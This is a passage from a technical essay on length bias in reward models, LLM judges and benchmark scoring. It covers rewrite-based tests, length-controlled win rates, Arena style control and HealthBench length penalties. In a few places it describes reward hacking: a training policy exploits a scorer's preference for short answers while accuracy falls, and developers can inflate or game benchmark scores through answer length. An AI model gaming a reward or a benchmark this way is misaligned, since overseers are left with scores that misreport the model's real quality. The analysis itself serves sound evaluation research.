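The experiment probably overstates the benefit of brevity, though. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt could have turned some failures into successes. Asking for only the answer also raised the larger models' accuracy, to 61.7%. The brevity test didn't include the other 1,370 problems, where large models had less room to improve. If brief answers were 2.2 points less accurate on those, the overall gain would disappear.

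The instructions also changed the format of the answers. The scoring program searched each answer for a recognizable choice or number and marked it wrong if it found none, and it allowed at most 512 tokens. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't specify a format, but the brief one required the letter and one sentence of explanation. Some of the gain may therefore have come from answers being easier to score. Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly. The error rate could be higher among the large models' answers that the program marked wrong.

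Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, make this more plausible. The gap between small and large models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions need elaboration. But the ordinary prompt already limited answers to "Yes" or "No", while the supposedly brief prompt allowed ten words and required a reason. BoolQ therefore didn't test brevity, and the larger models' modest improvement can't have come from a request for less text.

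On mathematics problems, a 13-point lead for the small models became an 8-point lead for the large ones. This reversal is more interesting because the longer text was the model's working and could have caused its mistakes, but it rests on only 13 problems. Hakim's reading of 100 failures doesn't establish the cause either. Hakim classed many of them as over-reasoning, but the definition was a long incorrect answer, which a model can write without the length having caused the mistake.

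*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images. One model wrote two to three times as much as a concise one, without using the text for reasoning, and was less accurate in every category. In the category with the widest gap, 54.9 points, the wordier model mostly failed to produce valid coordinates for objects in the image. Step-by-step reasoning improved another model's accuracy in some categories, though by less in its larger version. The models had different training, so length wasn't the only difference between them.

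Asking a model to be concise can make its answers less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on real and satirical news, with either neutral instructions or a request to be concise. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country did, so a good answer must reject the premise. When asked to be concise, 11 of the models became significantly less resistant to misinformation, by up to 20%.

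Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room for nuance or justification. That may be right, but a model can correct a false premise in five words: "None, that story is satire." The instruction to be brief may also have led models to assume that the question had a simple answer. Long answers can also be false. In the paper's example of misinformation, the model names Italy, cites *Le Monde* and describes a confidential agreement between the leaders of two countries.

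### Answers that need the space

How much quality an answer loses when it is shortened depends on what is left out. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) made models more likely to stop early, but only once the answer was structurally complete. These answers averaged 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for ordinary answers and 6.46 for ordinary answers cut off at the same length.

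The small drop in score with controlled stopping suggests that most of the omitted text had added little. If the scoring favoured longer answers, the true drop would be even smaller. The much lower score for truncated answers partly reflects missing content, since an important warning may come at the end. But an answer that stops mid-sentence also looks broken, and the scores don't separate these two effects.

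In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted content more selectively. They drew up rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and used them to score reports written by AI agents that search the web. One item, for an oil and gas producer, is whether the report compares the company with named competitors on comparable figures. A report without that comparison could be shorter and still list the company's production, reserves and costs, but an investor would not know whether those figures were good. Deleting relevant material lowered scores for the affected questions, and padding did not detectably raise scores. The scores therefore responded to content, though they measured only whether an analysis was present, not whether it was correct.

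Longer research reports also scored higher in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another benchmark for such agents. The correlation between length and score was 0.20 to 0.28 for reports by ChatGPT and Gemini, which averaged roughly 6,300 and 7,500 words. *ResearchRubrics* attributes this partly to longer reports containing more information, since each point depends on a specific criterion. That is plausible, but correlations of this size mean that length accounted for only 4–8% of the variation in scores.

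Some requests do call for thousands of words. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 144 research tasks with 44,102 criteria, about 306 per task. Each criterion checks whether the report covers a particular relationship between two subjects. At 15 words per relationship, full coverage would take about 4,600 words for the relationships alone. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 57% on a measure combining breadth and depth of coverage, so even strong agents left out much of this material. But the criteria came from links between Wikipedia articles, and a report can earn credit for many relationships that the person asking would rather have skipped.

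## Tests that separate the effect of length from the effect of content

A long answer may score highly because of its content, its length, or both. The easiest tests for separating these effects use existing scores, while the strongest involve editing the answers.

### Correlations across and within prompts

The quickest test is to score a large collection of answers with a reward model and correlate reward with length. A strong positive correlation suggests length bias, but differences between prompts can also produce one, and may have done so in Shen and colleagues' plot.

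| Prompt | Length of two short answers | Rewards | Length of two long answers | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing point of water | 20 words | 1 and 3 | 40 words | 1 and 3 |
| How to sleep better | 120 words | 3 and 5 | 160 words | 3 and 5 |
| Dinners for a week | 300 words | 5 and 7 | 400 words | 5 and 7 |

Across all 12 answers, the correlation between length and reward is 0.82. Yet for each prompt, the long answers earn exactly the same rewards as the short ones. To see this in the statistics, subtract each prompt's average length and average reward from the figures for its answers:

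$$\tilde \ell_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \bar \ell_i, \qquad \tilde r_{ij} = r_{ij} - \bar r_i$$

where *i* is the prompt and *j* the answer. The correlation between these adjusted figures is zero. GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so this reward model would give it no reason to lengthen them.

Pooling prompts can also hide a real relationship. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled theirs, answers that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to contain as many false claims as other answers, or fewer, because hard prompts led to both low rubric scores and many errors. The positive correlation between rubric scores and false claims appeared only after they subtracted each prompt's average.

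A correlation within prompts is better evidence than one across prompts, but the longer answers may still say more. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of model judges in medicine, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. The study compared answers within the same question and judge and adjusted for which model wrote each answer, but it didn't hold content fixed.

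Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, shows how a correlation between length and score can mislead. Six judges graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and for every judge the median correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. But one of the two models that wrote the answers used about 520 characters per answer and the other about 230, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, and that longer answers scored higher because they tended to cover more. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the wordier model may have written weaker answers whose scores the judges raised for length.

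### Length-only baselines and matched lengths

Another test measures how well a rule that always picks the longer answer predicts people's choices. If the rule does almost as well as a reward model, the reward model's accuracy is poor evidence that it has learned to judge content.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the same idea to a method that reduces bias by changing how much each training pair counts. Weights based on length alone also raised the reward model's accuracy on hard test pairs, so higher accuracy on those pairs doesn't by itself show that a method has corrected a bias subtler than length.

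Agreement with the length rule doesn't prove bias. In the legal comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the better work was almost always longer, so a rater who ignored length and always picked the better work would have agreed with the rule almost every time.

A reward model that relies on length should do badly on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from public chatbot votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. Some votes are careless, so the set will include pairs where people chose the shorter answer by mistake, and even a reward model with no length bias will lose some accuracy on these. Testing the same model on similar pairs where people chose the longer answer would show whether it does much better on those.

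Human choices can also serve as the baseline. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, measures how much more strongly each judge favours longer answers than people do. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama-3.3-70B, while two smaller judges favoured longer answers about 2 points less than people did. This comparison allows for detail that people find useful, but it can't detect any bias that people and judges share.

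Comparing only answers of similar length rules out length as the reason one model beats another. If the model's lead remains, something other than length must contribute to it. If the lead disappears, either length bias or useful extra content may have produced it. The matched answers may also be unusual, because when a terse model and a wordy one produce answers of equal length, the terse model's answer is probably more thorough than usual and the wordy model's briefer than usual.

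Where few answers match, a regression can estimate the result at equal length. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) fits

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta$$

where *P* is the probability of a given outcome and Δ is the difference in tokens between the two candidates. Setting Δ to zero leaves β₀, the result at equal length. In a task about utilitarianism, every reward model preferred the longer candidate, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14. At those values, ten extra tokens turn an even chance into one of 67–80%. Yet accuracy at equal length stayed within 0.03 of the original figure. A reward model can thus have a clear preference for length that explains little of its performance on a particular test.

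### Adjusting for content

If researchers can measure content, they can ask whether length predicts reward among answers with equal content:

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + b\,\ell_{ij} + c\,k_{ij} + \text{error}$$

Here α*ᵢ* accounts for differences between prompts and *k* measures content, for example as the number of correct points or as Hu and colleagues' information mass. A positive *b* suggests length bias.

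The weakness is that *k* is never exact. In the earlier linear example, suppose that the judge measures informativeness perfectly and ignores length, while the researcher has only the noisy content measure. As before, the regression still gives length a positive weight, because length is correlated with the content that the researcher failed to measure. This weight shrinks as the content measure improves. The opposite error is also possible, since adjusting for *k* can hide a length bias if *k* comes from a judge that favours long answers.

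*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by subtracting the human score from the judge's score and regressing the difference on length. In simulated ratings of short requests written by language learners, the difference rises by 0.23 scale points for every additional 9.5 words. The simulation had this bias built in, and earlier checks of consistency and agreement had missed it. Random errors in the human scores make the estimate less precise but don't create a slope. However, a preference for length shared by the judge and the human raters would cancel out, as it does in *PRIMEAPE*'s comparison.

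### Changing the answer

Editing an answer gives stronger evidence because the researcher controls what changes. Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at nearly three times the length, then tested whether five reward models still preferred them to incorrect solutions of ordinary length. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often at either length.

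| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse with the verbose solutions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for wordiness. Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards rose with length across prompts in a general test set (a correlation of 0.27), which on its own would have suggested that the model favored longer answers.

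The rewrites may have changed more than length, though. A small model that expands a solution threefold can introduce mistakes, which a reward model should penalize. Rewriters also fix typos, tidy the layout and change the tone, so a longer rewrite of a sloppy original may score higher because it is cleaner.

One remedy is to compare two rewrites of the same answer, so that both versions have been through the rewriter. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* does this in its length test, which compares a longer rewrite with a shorter one. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a general method and work out when it gives the right answer.

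### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues use film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether the opening vowel affected the reward, which it should not. One such review scored −7.6. They told GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

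To measure length, the method shortens a long answer and then lengthens it again, or lengthens a short answer and then shortens it. The estimated effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(\text{shortened, then lengthened}) - r(\text{shortened}) & \text{if the original is long} \\ r(\text{lengthened}) - r(\text{lengthened, then shortened}) & \text{if the original is short} \end{cases}$$

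and the average of δ over many answers estimates the average effect. The original's score doesn't appear in the formula. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues list the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. A short, informal answer on the history of shooting games scored 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and it still scored 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from cleaning up the prose rather than from the added length. Across all eight answers, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average when it or the shorter version is the original, but only 0.002 higher when both are rewrites. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of a bias, but they show how much rewriting itself can change the reward.

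The method was also more stable in a larger test, which used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier should respond to whether a film review is positive, not to its length. As Reber and colleagues made positive reviews more likely to be long, the naive estimate (the average score of long reviews minus that of short ones) rose sharply, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

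On real reward models, naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than estimates from two rewrites. One reward model designed to reduce length bias also improved less by the rewrite-based measure than by the naive one. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They tested too few reward models to support that as a general conclusion, and training can exploit even a small preference for length. Still, their results are a good reason to distrust claims based on a simple comparison of long and short answers.

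The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening the answer, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of length without interacting with it. Typo correction probably meets the first assumption, but changes in content don't, because a model may add facts when asked for a longer answer and remove them when asked for a shorter one. Double rewriting would then attribute the value of those facts to length, so someone still has to check that the longer version adds no new information.

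An example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate length from content. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The supposedly padded answer also mentions aerobic exercise, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, so it might be reasonable to prefer it for its content.

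Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to judge 100 of the double-rewritten pairs, with three votes on each. They report how often a model chooses the longer version, which was 60.1%, and how often its choice differs from the majority vote. A model can often disagree with people even if both choose the longer version equally often. If each did so 60% of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on 48% of pairs. Detecting length bias requires comparing the model's rate of choosing the longer version with the human rate.

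### Padding and truncation

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judges both by adding filler and by removing content. In 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated a short answer without adding facts, lengthening it from 64 words to 178 on average. In 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a full answer of about 485 words to 182 at a sentence boundary, so the longer version was more complete.

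The score for the expansion pairs is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one, with ties counting for neither. The score for the truncation pairs is the share of verdicts favoring the complete answer. Soumik predicted three patterns.

| What the judge responds to | Expansion score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Positive | Near 1 |
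| Quality | Zero or negative | Near 1 |
| Neither | Zero | About 0.5 |

The results differed between judges. The middle columns show the results for two prompts. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second also asked for rubric scores, and Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders.

| Judge | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, with reasoning | Expansion, reasoning and rubric | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
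|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. With only 50 pairs, a neutral judge that never declared a tie would score beyond ±0.28 by chance about one time in 20. The evidence of a bias towards longer text is therefore strong for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Claude's result is too weak to show that it penalizes padding.

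In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so a judge that always rejected the expansion would have scored −0.36 instead of −1. The test therefore measures a preference for longer text better than it measures a preference for filler.

All five judges usually recognized the complete answer, but some also favoured padding. A judge that scored answers as in the earlier example, with one point per tip and 0.003 per word, would do both. It would prefer a complete answer to a truncated one because the complete answer has more tips and more words, and it would prefer a padded answer to the original because of the extra words. High accuracy on the truncation test therefore shows that a judge can tell complete answers from truncated ones, but it doesn't rule out length bias. A harder test would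 replace an important tip with filler. The example judge would choose the worse answer if it was more than 333 words longer than the original.

Better agreement with people doesn't guarantee less length bias either. With the reasoning and rubric prompt, Claude's agreement with human verdicts on another benchmark rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its expansion score moved from −0.12 to +0.14.

### A procedure for a training run

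A team could combine these tests as follows, with the first five steps before training and the rest during it.

1. Sample at least eight answers to each of several hundred prompts from the policy, score them, and calculate the correlation between reward and length within each prompt. Treat a clear correlation in either direction as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bias.

2. Compare the reward model's accuracy on preference pairs with that of always choosing the longer answer. Report its accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer and the shorter answer.

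3. Edit a sample of answers in three ways: add filler, remove an important point, and replace an important point with filler. Have someone who knows the subject check the edits. If a model makes them, compare rewrites with rewrites, and collect human votes on the same pairs. The edits work for rubric rewards as well.

4. Work out how many words of filler offset the loss of one important point. Set an acceptable figure before looking at the results, because a policy will respond to the size of the bonus as well as its direction.

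5. Use the reward model to select the best of many answers, and check whether the selected ones are more correct or merely longer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. They recommend testing with at least two policies and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

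6. During training, record answer length, reward and an independent measure of correctness on the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint. Pause if length changes quickly and reward rises while correctness doesn't. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a scoring model favoured short responses, and the policy cut their length by 73% within 100 steps. Its reward went from 0.19 above its true accuracy to 0.70 above it, while validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

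7. Repeat the edits on the policy's latest answers at regular intervals, since it may have found a kind of padding that the original sample didn't contain. Before continuing a paused run, have people compare old and new answers of similar length, then read the longest new answers and mark what a reader could do without.

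## Benchmark scores that adjust for length

Public benchmarks rank models whose answers differ greatly in length, and developers can often raise a model's score just by making its answers longer. Some benchmarks therefore adjust scores for length. This requires an estimate of either how long a good answer should be or how much extra length usually raises the score.

### An allowance for each fact

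One such correction dates from 2003, when TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?" and "What is a golden parachute?" An assessor listed the facts that an answer might contain, called nuggets, and marked each as vital or merely acceptable. The assessor then checked which nuggets appeared in each system's answer.

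Suppose there are *R* vital nuggets, and an answer of ℓ characters, not counting spaces, contains *r* of them plus *a* acceptable ones. TREC computed

$$\text{recall} = \frac{r}{R}, \qquad \text{precision} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{100\,(r+a)}{\ell}\right), \qquad F = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Each nugget adds 100 characters to the answer's length allowance, and precision falls only when the answer exceeds the total. Acceptable nuggets increase the allowance but not recall, so a system can include them without losing points. Ellen Voorhees, who ran the evaluation, explained that length was a crude substitute for true precision, which would require counting all the separate facts in an answer. Assessors in a pilot study had been unable to do this.

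The strength of the penalty depends on β, which sets how much more recall counts than precision. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 from 2004. The table shows how both settings score three invented answers to a question with five vital nuggets.

| Answer | Vital nuggets | Acceptable nuggets | Characters | Precision | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 4 | 2 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
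| Padded | 4 | 2 | 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Very long | 5 | 2 | 3,000 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

With β = 5, a system scores highest by writing 3,000 characters to include one more vital fact, whereas the concise answer scores higher with β = 3.

This method is attractive because the permitted length grows with the content. An answer with twelve listed facts may be twice as long as one with six. But someone has to list the facts for every question, and a useful fact missing from the list doesn't increase the permitted length. The method also allows the same 100 characters for a date as for a complicated mechanism.

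### Removing length from a win rate

Chat benchmarks usually have no list of facts. AlpacaEval, for example, reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's reference answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

If *P* is the probability that the judge prefers model *m*'s answer to prompt *x*, the regression is

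$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_m + \varphi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x$$

Here *a*ₘ is the model's general quality relative to the reference, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of Δ. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the prompts are and in how well models handle hard prompts.

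After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate *P* for each of the 805 prompts and average the results. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, so the first and last terms are zero, but all its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. Its predicted win rate is 65% with the length term and 50% without it.

When the same GPT-4 model was asked for concise, ordinary or verbose answers, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

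The first result is more informative than the improved correlation. It shows that, with the length correction, a developer can gain much less by adding "be verbose" to a prompt. The correlation with the Arena ranking was already high, and that ranking had no correction for length, so it partly reflected voters' own preference for long answers. The improvement suggests that the correction brought GPT-4's judgements closer to those of people, who may also have overvalued length.

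The regression also can't separate useful length from padding. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more information to give, φ will include some of the value of that information, as in the earlier example where length predicted informativeness because the content measure was noisy. The correction then lowers the model's score for giving that information. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the reference, the result at equal length is an extrapolation to answers the model rarely writes. Hu and colleagues avoid this extrapolation with AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

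Someone might also exploit the correction by cutting a model's answers short, so that the regression attributes the model's losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by penalizing large values of φ when they fit the regression.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a related correction, called style control, in August 2024. The site already estimated each model's strength θ from votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists:

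$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k b_k d_k, \qquad d_k \propto \frac{x_{A,k}-x_{B,k}}{x_{A,k}+x_{B,k}}$$

For length, *x* is the number of tokens. The difference between the two counts is relative to their total, so 400 tokens against 200 counts the same as 40 against 20. The leaderboard then ranks models by θ alone.

In the Arena team's first analysis, the coefficient for length was about 0.25 per standard deviation, while those for the three kinds of formatting were around 0.03 or less. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. The effect is modest, but many leading models are close together on the leaderboard. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped after the correction, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In 2025 the site made style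 control the default for its leaderboard.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, but the Arena uses one coefficient for all of them. A shared coefficient makes it harder for an unusual model to distort its own correction, but it also gives a model that uses the extra space well the same deduction as one that pads. The Arena team acknowledged that length may be correlated with quality in ways the regression doesn't capture, so the coefficient isn't a clean measure of bias.

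### The HealthBench rule

HealthBench scores each answer against physicians' criteria, and OpenAI now subtracts a fixed amount for length. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two reasons: longer answers have more opportunities to meet criteria, and needlessly long ones can be less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI also acknowledges that a longer answer may be better if it contains more valuable information.

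The rule for an answer of ℓ characters with a raw score of *s* points out of 100 is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. The rate *c* is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset called HealthBench Hard, and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on requests from clinicians. It is only 0.20 on a fourth version, HealthBench Consensus, because raw scores there are already around 95 and extra text can add little.

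The table combines these results with the ones that OpenAI later published for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | HealthBench: characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional: characters | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
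| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score on HealthBench and the lowest adjusted one. Its answers exceed 2,000 characters by an average of 2,222, which lowers its score by 13.3 points, from 64.2 to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are an average of 236 characters short of 2,000, which raises its score by 1.4 points, from 55.6 to 57.0. The adjustment turns GPT-5.1's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol into a 6.1-point deficit.

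Because OpenAI publishes the raw score and the average length as well, readers can work out how far such a reversal depends on the chosen rate. Two models tie when

$$c = 500 \times \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\ell_1 - \ell_2}$$

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol would tie at a length penalty of 500 × 8.6/2,458, or 1.75 points per 500 characters. The HealthBench rate of 2.99 is well above that, so it would put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. At the Professional rate of 1.47, GPT-5.1 would still lead by about 1.4 points.

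The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5 is closer. Astra's raw HealthBench score is 6.2 points lower than GPT-5's, but its adjusted score is 0.6 points higher. The adjusted scores tie at a rate of 2.71, so lowering OpenAI's rate by 10% would make them almost equal. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5 scores 41.6 and Astra 34.2 before adjustment, while afterwards GPT-5 scores 34.7 and Astra 36.6. The adjusted scores on this benchmark tie at a rate of 3.13. Whether these benchmarks show progress from GPT-5 to Astra depends on how much the reader values shorter answers.

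The Professional results are much less sensitive to the length penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher raw score than GPT-5.5 and writes shorter answers, and GPT-6 Astra scores higher still with even shorter answers. No length penalty could reverse either comparison. GPT-5.1 has the longest answers on this benchmark and the lowest raw score, so length alone doesn't produce a high score. OpenAI recommends the Professional version for comparing frontier models because it believes that HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further improvement.

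Using the right rate for each benchmark also matters. MeditronFO used the Professional rate to adjust its HealthBench scores for length, and four of six fine-tuned models improved. At OpenAI's HealthBench rate of 2.99 points, only OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-9B would have improved, and EuroLLM-9B by just 0.3 points. But MeditronFO used a different grader, so that rate may not have been right either.

### Where the rate comes from

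Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* that OpenAI estimated the relationship between response length and score for HealthBench Professional by comparing scores at different levels of verbosity. They used a similar method for their own Chinese-language benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, and published enough detail to show what a length-adjustment rate measures.

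Zhao and colleagues asked two models to interpret 284 standardized clinical scenarios and 122 scenarios based on real laboratory reports. They worded the request in three ways, to get a concise but complete answer, an ordinary one or a detailed one. The median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. For each model and type of scenario, they fitted a straight line through the three average lengths and scores. The table converts the slopes to points out of 100 per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

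| Model | Standardized scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6–10.4) | 5.2 (3.3–7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4–6.0) | 5.7 (3.3–8.3) |

They averaged the four slopes to get a single rate of 5.75 points per 1,000 characters and applied it to ten models. On the standardized scenarios, DeepSeek's slope is nearly twice Qwen's, though their confidence intervals overlap slightly. If the difference is real, the common rate corrects too little for length in models like DeepSeek and too much in models like Qwen.

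A model asked for detail adds clinical content as well as words, and Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that the slope combines the two effects. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of padding. It measures how many points a model typically gains by elaborating, so subtracting it removes the ordinary benefit of saying more, including the part that comes from correct and useful information. After the adjustment, a model benefits from writing more only if its extra text raises its score faster than extra text did for the models used to estimate the slope.

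In this case the adjustment changed few rankings. All ten models kept their ranks on the laboratory reports. On the standardized scenarios, the rank correlation between raw and adjusted scores was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. Their raw scores were so close that adjusting with even the lowest of the four slopes would have swapped them.

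Zhao and colleagues describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and say that the scores don't remove the influence of length. This is a sensible way to use them, because a rate estimated from two models shouldn't be treated as precise, and a ranking that holds across a range of plausible rates is more convincing than one that depends on a particular rate.

### What a single rate rewards

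Under a fixed rate, adding a sentence raises the adjusted score only if it earns more points on average than its length deducts. HealthBench deducts about 0.6 points per 100 characters. In the earlier rubric example, each of the 20 speculative sentences added an expected 0.5 points. If each takes 100 characters, a model should write none of them at the HealthBench rate, but all 20 at the Professional rate, which deducts only 0.3 points per 100 characters.

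The adjustment can therefore discourage guessing without changing the rubric, but it penalizes useful sentences at the same rate. At the HealthBench rate, the earlier 340-character paragraph on when to call an ambulance would lose two points for length and earn only one, so a model would score higher by leaving it out. Whether the paragraph should be left out depends on how likely the patient is to need an ambulance, which the rate doesn't reflect.

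If the rubric gives important content proper weight, omitting it usually loses more points than it saves. In the sleep apnea example, advising a sleep test takes 33 characters and earns 10 points out of 100, while leaving it out saves about 0.2 points of penalty. A length penalty is risky when the rubric omits or underweights important content, because it rewards removing content that raw scoring already fails to reward.

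Applied literally, the rule's bonus for short answers adds 12 points to an empty answer on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. An empty answer would meet hardly any criteria, but 15.7 points is nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score on HealthBench Hard. The bonus matters little for the models in OpenAI's table, since an average length of 1,760 characters adds only 1.4 points. It could matter more for a weak model that answers in a sentence or two.

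Med Evidence Bench limits this problem for the most dangerous answers by giving a score of zero to any answer that contains a listed safety-critical error, however short it is. But an answer that is only incomplete can still gain from being short. A benchmark could go further by withholding the bonus for brevity until an answer includes all the essential content. Someone would have to mark the essential criteria in advance, much as TREC's assessors marked vital nuggets.

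The same rate also applies to every question, regardless of how long the answer needs to be. A 1,900-character answer to a question about the freezing point of water would get a small bonus, although nearly all of it is unnecessary. A 3,500-character clinical summary would lose 9 points on HealthBench even if every line belonged there. This needn't change the ranking of models that all write summaries of the proper length, since they all lose the same 9 points, but a model that leaves out needed material would score higher than them if that material would have earned fewer points than its length would have lost.

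The right length for an answer can depend on the risks as well as the question. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations. Extra detail can be risky in such conversations, and a character count wouldn't distinguish it from a harmless digression.

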